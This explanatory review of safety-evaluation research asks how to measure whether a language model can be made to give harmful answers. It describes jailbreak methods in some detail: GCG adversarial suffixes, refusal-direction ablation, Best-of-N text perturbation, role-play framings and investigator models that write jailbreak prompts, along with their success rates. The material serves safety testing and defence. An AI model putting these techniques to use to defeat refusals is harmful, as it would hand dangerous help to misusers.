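# Whether an AI model can show a behaviour, and how natural the route to it is

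## What it means for a behaviour to be possible, and for the route to it to be natural

Safety evaluation tests whether a language model will give dangerous help, harm the people who use it or take damaging actions of its own. A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train the chat versions to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, and evaluators then check how well the training worked. Some search for any input that defeats the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. Others count failures over a fixed collection of requests, or change the model's internal computation. Any of these tests can produce harmful text. How worrying that text is depends on whether ordinary users will ever come across the same route to it by accident, and how much work it takes to find that route deliberately.

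The prompt is the text that goes into the model. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. It uses the last of these to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable token. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that a researcher adds to the activations, or removes from them, while the model runs, to shift its answers in a particular way.

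### One refusal and two ways around it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the chat model Llama-3 8B for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model declined. They had found a direction in its activations by comparing harmful and harmless requests, and when they removed that direction and repeated the request, the model wrote the article. The same operation reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests in each of 13 open models.

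A separate test on the smallest of those models, Qwen 1.8B, left the internals unchanged and added a suffix to the requests. The suffix was a string of tokens produced by an automated search, and such strings usually mean nothing to a human reader. With the suffix added, the model complied with requests it had otherwise refused.

The three results for Qwen 1.8B concern the same sort of request but support different conclusions. The plain refusal shows that refusing is the model's most probable reply to that wording. It doesn't show how the model would reply to other wordings, or to the same wording on the five-thousandth try. The suffix result shows that there is at least one text anyone could type that gets the answer. The result with the direction removed shows that refusal training left the model able to write the harmful text. But nobody can remove the direction from a chat window, and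 the altered model is not quite the one the developer shipped. None of the three results measures how often the behaviour occurs.

### Three quantities

Let q(x) be the probability that a judge rates the model's sampled answer to the prompt x as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call this query-level risk and measured it by sampling many answers to each prompt. On 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% under greedy decoding. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

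That result exposes a trap in the word "possible". A language model assigns some probability, however small, to every token, so unless the software cuts off the improbable ones, every finite text is a possible answer to every prompt. In that sense every model can do everything, and the claim is useless. A meaningful claim needs a threshold t, say one half, and a set X of inputs that the test allows. The three quantities are then:

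- Existence: is there any x in X with q(x) ≥ t?
- Rate: R(D), the average of q(x) when prompts come from a reference distribution D.
- Least cost: K, the smallest c(x) among all x in X with q(x) ≥ t, where c(x) is the effort of finding and using x.

In tests that change activations, a vector v replaces the prompt and its length replaces the effort, so K is the length of the shortest vector that produces the behaviour.

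Webb, Rainforth and colleagues drew this distinction before chatbots, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), for image classifiers and for a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Researchers verifying networks had traditionally checked only whether a counterexample exists. Most real networks have one, so a manufacturer deciding whether to deploy learns little from the check. Webb and colleagues proposed estimating the probability of a violation instead. They also rejected the other popular measure, the smallest distortion that fools the network, because it "conveys little information about the prevalence of adversarial examples".

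Few inferences between the three hold. A finite K means that a working input exists, and so does a rate of t or more, since an average cannot exceed its largest member. But two models that both have a working input can differ widely in rate and K. One model might refuse everything harmful unless the prompt contains a secret password of 20 random tokens, while another slips on one ordinary question in a thousand, with no pattern to the slips. The first has a rate of practically zero and a K beyond any attacker's means. The second has a far higher rate, and an attacker who will take any slip needs about a thousand tries. If somebody leaks the password, the first model's rate stays practically zero among people who have not seen the leak, but its K drops to a few seconds of typing.

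The rate also depends on D. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems with harmful requests, first stated plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, but three of the eight systems did better under attack. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, including that a system may detect the form of a jailbreak and refuse for that reason alone, or may fail to interpret the transformed request. They treat baseline safety and robustness to attack as related but separate properties, and these results support that distinction.

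### A suffix against a one-in-a-million failure

The suffixes in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had 20 adjustable tokens. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible suffixes, and a uniform random draw has about a 1 in 10^90 chance of producing a given one. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If every one of them ended in 20 random tokens, a given suffix would be expected to appear about 2 × 10^-81 times a day.

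Real users do not type random tokens, of course, and more than one suffix works. Neither point rescues the rate. If 10^60 different suffixes worked, the chance per draw would still be 1 in 10^30. (How many really work, nobody knows.)

Suppose a failure occurs in one of every million ordinary queries. It will happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries, or about 2,500 times a day at ChatGPT's volume. A tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has a 99% chance of never seeing it.

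Judged by rate, the second failure is worse by more than eighty orders of magnitude. That comparison is right for ordinary users but wrong for misuse, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Once a suffix is public, anyone can paste it, and the same suffix can work on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and found that it worked on 84% of 100 new ones against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Publishing a suffix therefore changes D. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) explain that they care about very rare inputs because a shift in the distribution can make them common, especially when an adversary chooses the shift.

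*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019), an earlier proposal, made the opposite assumption, that real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. It argued that a network therefore need only behave well with probability at least 1 − ε over those distributions. The assumption may be fair for a sensor on a machine, but some of the people who write to a public chatbot are trying to break it.

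### Four things "natural" can mean

Researchers often describe a prompt or a failure as natural or realistic. These words can mean that the input is likely in real use (which depends on D), that it reads like ordinary text, or that an attacker can find it with little effort. In experiments on activations, they can mean that the altered internal state is close to states that prompts alone produce.

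These often travel together, which is probably why one word does for all of them. They can also disagree, and the clearest case is readability against cheapness. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured the two separately. For readability they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of real text, and scored a prompt by how unusual its pairs are. For cost they counted the arithmetic operations needed to produce the attack. Across ten open models, an attack that swaps suffix tokens at random and keeps the improvements succeeded on 89% of requests on average. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, managed 13%. The random search was also the cheapest of the five attacks they compared. When they required every prompt to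 pass a filter that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text, the random search, adapted to the filter, still reached 82%. (Passing does not make a string readable, since the filter looks only at neighbouring pairs and is lenient about those.)

A person who took "unreadable" to mean "impractical" would have ranked these attacks backwards.

A prompt that no ordinary user would write can still produce an internal state that looks ordinary along a given direction. Arditi and colleagues measured the activations of Qwen 1.8B at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. On harmful requests the refusal direction was strongly present, and it stayed so when they appended random tokens. When they appended the optimised suffix instead, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. They tested only one suffix on one small model and measured one direction, so the rest of the internal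 state may have been as strange as the text.

How likely people are to write a prompt is also separate from how readable it is. For example, a three-page role-play about a chemist and her dying grandmother is perfectly readable, but almost nobody writes one except to get around a refusal.

### Who is harmed, and by what route

Which quantity matters depends on the threat. Four come up in the cases that follow.

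The first is misuse through a text interface. The attacker has black-box access, which Maple and colleagues define for their benchmark as control of the prompt alone, with no view of the weights, the developer's hidden instructions or the internal computation. A high K over text protects the public from this attacker. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much a low-effort attacker using the nonprofit's toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the difficulty in expert hours. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried,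 but although jailbreaks were possible for both models, they needed about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier.

Misuse of open weights is a different problem, because anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access and can read and change the activations or the weights. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the refusal direction by editing the weights, and put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. An attacker who can do this doesn't need clever prompts, so how well the model resists them hardly matters. Testers still need to find out how much harm the model could do with its refusals gone.

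The third threat is accidental harm to ordinary users who aren't seeking anything harmful. No one is attacking the model or searching for inputs that make it fail, so the measure is the failure rate in real traffic, multiplied by the volume of traffic and weighted by how bad each failure is.

The last case is a model that misbehaves unasked, for instance by deceiving its operators while carrying out a task. Again, nobody is searching for an input that produces the behaviour. The relevant property is the model's propensity, or how readily it does such things in the situations it will actually meet. In its work on self-replication, the AI Security Institute tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet, but notes that a perfect score would not show that a model "would attempt to do this spontaneously". The fourth meaning of natural matters most here. If a researcher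 has to push the activations into a state they never reach by themselves, the resulting misbehaviour is poor evidence about what the model will do when left alone.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

One harmful answer is enough to show that a model can produce one, but refusals can't rule it out, however many there are. The reason they can't is different for random sampling than for deliberate search.

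Random sampling at least gives a bound on the failure rate. If n independent draws from D show no failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean answers therefore leave room for a rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion queries. Wu and Hilton point out that when the true rate is well below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. Even a true rate of zero would rule out failures only within D's support, the set of inputs it can produce. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) states that the probability is zero if the support contains no adversarial example. A prompt with a pasted suffix may well lie outside that support.

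A failed deliberate search gives no such bound, because the searcher may be at fault. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B output each of 100 exact harmful strings. Two earlier search methods, run on the same model with the same number of adjustable tokens, produced none of them, while Zou and colleagues' own method produced 88. An evaluator who had tried only the two earlier methods would have had no harmful outputs to report. FAR.AI says its failure to break some models is "not a certificate of safety", and adds that it deliberately held some attacks back. Its $14,000 figure applies to one toolkit, and a better toolkit would lower it.

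For some networks, formal verification can prove that no input in a given region violates a property, but Webb and colleagues reported in 2018 that it did not scale even to common image classifiers. Their method scales further but does not provide a proof, because it stops and returns zero when its running estimate drops below a floor the user set in advance.

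## Optimised jailbreak suffixes

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, often as role-plays or invented scenarios. Zou and colleagues automated this with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix. GCG tests only whether a string of 20 tokens exists that makes a given model answer a given request.

### How the search works

GCG needs white-box access to the model it runs on. A formula for how harmful an answer is would be hard to write, so GCG instead searches for a suffix that makes the reply likely to begin with an affirmative phrase, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun to comply usually continues. The target includes the restated request because a suffix containing an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

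The loss, the quantity that the search tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target phrase:

L = −log p(target phrase | request + suffix)

Text comes in whole tokens, so the search can't adjust a suffix by small amounts. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token, and running the model on all of them at every step would take too long. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would change the loss. The estimate is crude because it extends a slope at one point to a jump between two different tokens, but it is good enough to make a shortlist. Zou and colleagues kept the 256 most promising tokens for each position, drew 512 swaps at random from that shortlist, ran the model on all 512 and kept the best one. After 500 rounds, the search had tried 256,000 candidates.

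AutoPrompt, an older method, works in nearly the same way as GCG, but at each step it picks one position in advance and considers token swaps only there. With the same number of candidate swaps per step, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduce 3% of a set of harmful strings exactly, while GCG made it reproduce 57%.

To find a universal suffix, the search adds up the losses for several requests and looks for one suffix that lowers the total. It starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Including losses from several models in the total makes the suffix more likely to work on models the attacker can't inspect.

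### What a success rate counts

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests given to five commercial chatbots. GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the requests, PaLM-2 with 66.0%, Claude 1 with 47.9%, GPT-4 with 46.9% and Claude 2 with 2.1%. Without a suffix, none complied with more than 8%.

These numbers are now out of date. Even in 2023, the numbers for Claude 1 and Claude 2 differed widely, and FAR.AI's cost estimates for 2026 models vary more than 200-fold. When Maple and colleagues rebuilt published attacks for their 2026 benchmark, they could not reproduce some of the original success rates. They suggest that newer models may be less susceptible to attacks introduced several years ago. They also point out that papers lack a standard definition of success. Some count any answer that is not an explicit refusal,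 while others require the answer to do what the harmful request asked.

An attack success rate of 86.6% means that for 86.6% of requests, at least one of the four suffixes the experimenters tried worked. (The best of the short suffixes, used alone, scored 47.4% on GPT-3.5.) This is different from a probability of failure. The rate could reach 100% even if the working inputs for each request were a tiny fraction of all inputs and ordinary users never came across one. Testing more requests makes the rate more precise but doesn't show how common the working inputs are.

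With a universal suffix, the attacker runs the search once and can reuse the result. This lowers K, the least effort needed to produce a working input, for every request the suffix covers.

The same experiments show that a failed search is weak evidence that no working suffix exists. When Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, they jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56 of them. But the single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84 of 100 others. The two sets of 100 requests differ but come from the same collection, so working suffixes of the same length probably existed for many of the 44 requests on which the separate searches failed.

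### Fixing the prompt and searching the answers

GCG experiments usually check only the model's most probable answer. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) hold the prompt fixed and search through the possible answers. Their jailbreak oracle problem is to determine whether, for a given model, prompt, decoding method and judge, there is an answer that the judge calls a jailbreak and that has a probability of at least τ. Any single long answer is improbable, so τ shrinks with length. It equals ε times the typical probability of an answer of that length, and they mostly set ε to 1 in 10,000.

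Their program, BOA, first samples ten answers in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it explores the tree of possible continuations, trying unlikely opening tokens because the first few words tend to determine whether the model refuses. It stops after ten minutes. On 128 plain harmful requests, it found a jailbreak for 95.3% with Vicuna, 24.2% with Llama 3.1 8B and 7.0% with Llama 2. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found jailbreaks for 11.7% with Llama 3.1 8B.

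With GCG-type suffixes added, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable answer was a jailbreak for 25.0% of requests, and BOA found jailbreaks for 39.1%. So a suffix that appears to fail may still have made a harmful answer much easier to reach. BOA found far fewer jailbreaks in the model defended with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations. BOA found none under the default settings and found jailbreaks for 2.3% of requests under looser ones.

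Lin and colleagues treat a negative result as conclusive only if the search has covered everything above the threshold, which rarely happens. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found jailbreaks for 31 of the 128 requests and ran out of time on 89. It could rule out a jailbreak above the threshold for only the remaining eight.

If a typical 20-token answer has a probability of one in a million, setting ε = 1 in 10,000 lets in single answers with a probability as low as one in ten billion. Their description of this threshold as covering jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 generations is therefore too simple. Query-level risk is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers, which may be far larger than the probability of any one of them, and BOA doesn't compute that sum. The oracle can show that a harmful answer exists, much as GCG can show that a prompt eliciting one exists.

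### A theorem about prompts that always exist

If enough searching nearly always finds something, perhaps a working prompt exists for every model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of this. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

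- α is greater than zero.
- P₋ stays bad, with an expected score of at most some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first.
- P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each further sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average log-ratio greater than β, however long the text has become.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the model's expected score falls below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

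(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof uses Bayes' rule. A prompt that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ shifts the mixture towards P₋. Each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β, so a few sentences can outweigh even a very small α. Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Llama models. With log 1/α = 20 (α is about two in a billion), β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough.

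They also tried the construction on Llama 2 13B chat. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original model with the copy's output. The original model began behaving badly after about three sentences of this prompt, and a protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

If the assumptions hold, an evaluator learns nothing new from a bare report that some prompt breaks the model. But it is hard to know whether they hold. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem needs a bad part that stays bad under every prompt and never comes to resemble the good part. The evidence for this comes from fine-tuned stand-in models and from mild behaviours such as agreeableness. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, not several pages of correct instructions for something dangerous. It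 applies only to the model itself, and a company can add separate filters to check the model's inputs and outputs.

Existence results are also informative because a successful search produces a particular prompt. Models differ in how long that prompt is, how hard it is to find and how many other requests it works on. The theorem supports this, since the required length grows as α shrinks. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to say that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ will work. This gives a success rate, but no population of users draws its prompts from that distribution.

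### Counting attempts

The simplest way to measure how much effort a search took is to count the attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes an attack that needs no gradients and little skill. A program shuffles letters in a harmful request, changes capitals at random, adds small typing errors and submits the result. It repeats this with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the program has made N attempts.

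Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of 159 requests when asked each one once in plain words. This rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000 versions. Running 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o cost $9 and drew harmful answers to half the requests.

Hughes and colleagues fitted these results with a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

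where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts. A curve through the two Claude figures has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. It puts the halfway mark at about 250 attempts and predicts 88% after 100,000, so a tenfold increase in effort would gain ten percentage points. Such extrapolations can work reasonably well. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they consistently guessed too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

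The power law describes the average over a set of requests and would not hold for one request alone. If every attempt on a request has the same chance p of success, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which drops exponentially as N grows. Averaging over many requests gives a slower decline, because attempts on the very hard ones keep failing after the easy ones have succeeded. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats this averaging effect as well established but disputes that the data follow a clean power law. It also attributes a reported speed-up at large N to the limited number of requests in the datasets. Extending the curve far beyond the measured range, or applying it to a different set of requests, therefore needs some caution.

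The number of attempts also depends on what counts as an attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) proposes reporting queries to first success, calculated as (M + 1)/(k + 1) for a request with k successes among M stored attempts. Four successes in 100 attempts give about 20 queries. The measure makes sense only if the attempts differ, so the paper recommends checking what share of the responses are distinct. It takes the median only over requests with at least one success, which makes a model look easier to attack than it is if many requests had none.

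When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had succeeded, the prompts worked again only about 20% of the time. Many of these successes therefore wouldn't count as existence results by the standard of t = one half. This matters little to an attacker, who can easily try five more times.

### From attempts to expert hours

Queries are cheap, and a person who knows what to try is often harder to find. Zou and colleagues measured this early on, almost in passing. One of them took the requests for which the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, after which nearly all the requests worked.

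The UK AI Security Institute has measured the same resource in expert hours on much stronger safeguards. Its experts broke both of two models released six months apart, but the later one took 40 times as many hours. That is real progress, which a yes-or-no test would miss. Hours include the work of inventing an approach, which a query count leaves out, but they also depend heavily on who is testing and with what tools.

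Each of these measures of an attacker's effort is only an upper bound on K, and a better attack lowers that bound. Hughes and colleagues combined their method with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the start of the prompt with examples of a model complying. This reduced the number of attempts needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274, with no change to the model.

The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak once it circulates, and attackers must then look for another. The developer cannot force that fix on people who have downloaded a model's weights.

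### Filtering out unlikely text

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is a perplexity filter, which runs a language model over the incoming prompt and rejects text to which the model assigns too low a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives each token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30.

Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose 100 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 30, and an attacker appends 20 tokens with a perplexity of 20,000. The whole prompt's perplexity is only about 89, which an ordinary prompt containing computer code or a list of names might also reach. Scoring the prompt in short windows exposes the suffix, but it also flags more text that is unusual but harmless.

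An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for suffixes that pass it, as Boreiko and colleagues did with only a small drop in success rate. More fundamentally, an attack doesn't have to be gibberish, since people write readable jailbreaks by hand and researchers have trained models to write them.

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Its prompts are sampled from the bad component, and the full model gives any such text at least α times the probability that the bad component gives it. If log 1/α is 20 and the prompt is 100 tokens long, its perplexity under the full model is at most 1.22 times its perplexity under the bad component. A filter strict enough to catch such a prompt would also reject much ordinary writing.

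Results from 2026 are consistent with this. Across the systems that Maple and colleagues tested, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Attacks that encode the request, perturb its text or directly order the model to ignore its rules did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues withhold the names of the individual attacks, so readers can't tell whether GCG is among them. They also warn that a low rate for encoded requests may mean only that a system failed to decode them.

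A perplexity filter is still useful because it blocks one easy, fully automatic attack, which makes jailbreaking harder for attackers who know no other method.

### The same request, plain and disguised

The MLCommons benchmark separates two measurements that attack papers often merge. Maple and colleagues use "safety evaluation" to mean measuring how often a system gives a violating answer to an unmodified request, and "jailbreak evaluation" to mean measuring whether that behaviour gets worse when an attack transforms the same request. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the shares of safe answers with and without an attack. Each system receives 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first unmodified and then in versions transformed by 11 attacks. The judge and the rules are the same for both.

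The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points across very different systems. For the three smaller models, the mean was about 21 points. The three systems that did better under attack, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, were all large.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
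| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Refusals fell the most under attack for the requests that systems had refused most reliably in plain form. Maple and colleagues explain that these subjects have the most refusal behaviour to get around. A safety score based on plain requests would have ranked violent crime as the best-protected subject by a clear margin, but most of that margin disappears under attack. The plain figure is also fragile, because 1.56% is only three answers out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight systems).

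Neither column estimates how often real users meet unsafe answers. Maple and colleagues picked requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 trial systems and safe answers from as many of the rest as possible, which makes the test sensitive but not representative of real use. The attack column also doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. It averages over 11 fixed attacks, each in a single exchange, whereas a determined attacker would try all 11, keep whichever worked and adapt. Zou and colleagues counted a request as broken if any suffix worked, so their percentages aren't comparable with these.

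### When the judge is wrong

Every figure in this section depends on a person or program judging whether an answer was harmful. The early methods were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a page of nonsense would count as a success.

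For *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), five graduate students labelled the answers that five attacks obtained from four models. They accepted an answer only if it gave relevant, detailed and correct help. By their labels, the average success rate across the 20 combinations of attack and model was 11%, compared with 70% by phrase matching and 39% by a widely used GPT-4 judge. The worst overestimate was for an attack that hides requests inside code, used on the small model Vicuna, where phrase matching gave a success rate of 94% and the students' labels gave 2%. Models often misinterpret heavily disguised requests, and answer a different question or give steps too vague to help anyone.

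The students' standard is strict, and other researchers deliberately use a looser one. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the request, even if incomplete, reasoning that fragments can also help an attacker. Maple and colleagues score separately whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. For most kinds of harm, the top score on either makes the answer a violation, so a reply that approves of the act but gives no usable help can count as unsafe. This scoring suits a company checking whether its model follows a policy, but it overstates the danger when the question is how much a criminal would gain.

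Newer judges do better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human labels. The best, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set of answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks. JADES and that set come from the same paper, which might have favoured it, but it also came first on a second set that contained no refusals. On that second set, JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5% of answers, but calling every answer a failure would have been right on 78%, and more than a third of the answers the judge flagged as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks.

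On a calibration set of answers to attacked prompts, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it flagged safe answers that often throughout the benchmark, the measured unsafe rate would be at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65% even under attack. The judge must therefore wrongly flag safe answers less often on the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognise. This means the published error rates can't be used to correct the results, and Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

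False alarms matter most in a search that stops at the first success. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a model that never does anything wrong has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 1,000 attempts, and is almost certain to be flagged in 10,000. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every flagged answer themselves.

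## Investigator models that search among readable prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, searched for prompts that a person might plausibly write, unlike GCG suffixes, which nobody would type by accident. They trained a second language model, the investigator, to write prompts that elicit a given behaviour from the model under test, usually Llama-3.1 8B. The investigator does most of its searching during training and can then write prompts for behaviours that were not in its training, whereas GCG usually runs a new search for each target.

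### Working backwards from the answer

In the simplest version the target is an exact text y, and the investigator has to find a prompt x that makes the model produce it. Usually several will do. To get "over the lazy dog", one can write "The quick brown fox jumps" or "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". Bayes' rule gives each candidate a weight:

p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y)

The factor p(x) is the probability that the model under test assigns to the prompt x as text. It is far smaller for random tokens than for a sentence of the same length. The factor p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers y when given x. Dividing their product by p(y), the sum of that product over all possible prompts, makes the weights add up to one. The result, called the posterior, favours prompts that are both plausible as text and likely to cause the answer.

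Nobody can sum over all possible prompts, so Li and colleagues trained the investigator to approximate the posterior by maximising

average of log p(y | x) + β₁H − β₂C

H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which increases as they become more varied. C is the average of −log p(x), which is high when the prompts are implausible. When both weights are 1, the best possible investigator reproduces the posterior exactly.

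Their experiments used other weights. In one, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1, which makes the distribution that maximises the objective proportional to p(x)^(1/6) × p(y | x)^(5/3). If two prompts are equally likely to produce y but one is a million times less plausible as text, that prompt is only ten times less likely under this distribution. These weights favour prompts that work over prompts that read naturally much more strongly than Bayes' rule would.

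### Training the investigator

A model can answer a prompt in one run, but it is hard to work backwards from an answer to a prompt that produces it. Li and colleagues therefore began the supervised fine-tuning stage by running the model on a large collection of prompts and recording its most probable answers. They then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its answer. For the jailbreak experiments, they used 110,163 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. After this stage, the investigator wrote prompts on the right subject, but these often failed to make the model produce the target.

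The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for one target, and a program compares them in pairs by how likely each makes the target. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write the better prompt in each pair, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This made the prompts more effective, but some investigators ended up mostly writing "repeat after me" followed by the target.

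To get more variety, Li and colleagues adapted the Frank-Wolfe procedure, an optimisation method from 1956. It repeatedly solves a simplified version of a problem and averages each solution into the previous ones. Here each round is a new run of DPO, starting from the supervised model, with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log π(x | y)

where π is the mixture of investigators from earlier rounds and λ is β₁ − β₂. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the earlier investigators would write one prompt 100 times as often as another. The familiar prompt must then make the target ten times as likely to earn the same reward. The final investigator is a mixture of all the rounds.

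They tested this on 4,096 passages that Llama-3.1 8B had generated as continuations of web text. DPO alone reduced the entropy of the prompts from 0.90 to 0.40, and the mixture of four rounds raised it to 1.43. Prompts from later rounds took new approaches, such as opening with a table of facts or writing the sentences that would naturally come before the passage. On average, the mixture's prompts worked less well than DPO's, but its best prompt for each passage worked better.

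### What the 100% and the 85% count

The other test sets contain harmful or false material. Two come from AdvBench, the collection of harmful strings and requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. For the requests, the investigator looks for prompts that make the model begin its answer affirmatively, as GCG does, and a GPT-4 judge decides whether the answer is harmful. The remaining two sets use written criteria instead of exact text. The investigator first works out an answer that would meet the criteria, then a prompt that would produce that answer. For every success rate below, the investigator is allowed 25 prompts per target.

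| Test set | Targets | Supervised stage only | After DPO | Frank-Wolfe mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strings | 574 | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Common misconceptions | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant behaviours | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

The headline figure of 100% on harmful requests comes from another DPO investigator, one without the Frank-Wolfe stage. It differs from the 98% in the table by one request. Li and colleagues compare the 100% figure with 56% for GCG, but note that the GCG figure is for Llama 2 and a different selection of requests. Another published attack, which uses longer prompts, had also reached 100%.

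Li and colleagues generated 5,000 targets for DPO by showing a language model three items from the test set at a time and asking for more of the same kind. The 100% result is therefore good evidence about the kinds of harm in the test set and weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Prompts written for Llama-3.1 8B also worked for 98% of the requests on the larger Llama-3.3 70B, but for at most 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing WildChat with UltraChat, a synthetic dataset, reduced those last two figures to 8% and zero. A likely reason is that some of the real users in WildChat were trying to jailbreak ChatGPT. One prompt from the supervised stage begins "Hi chatgpt4. Please pretend to be".

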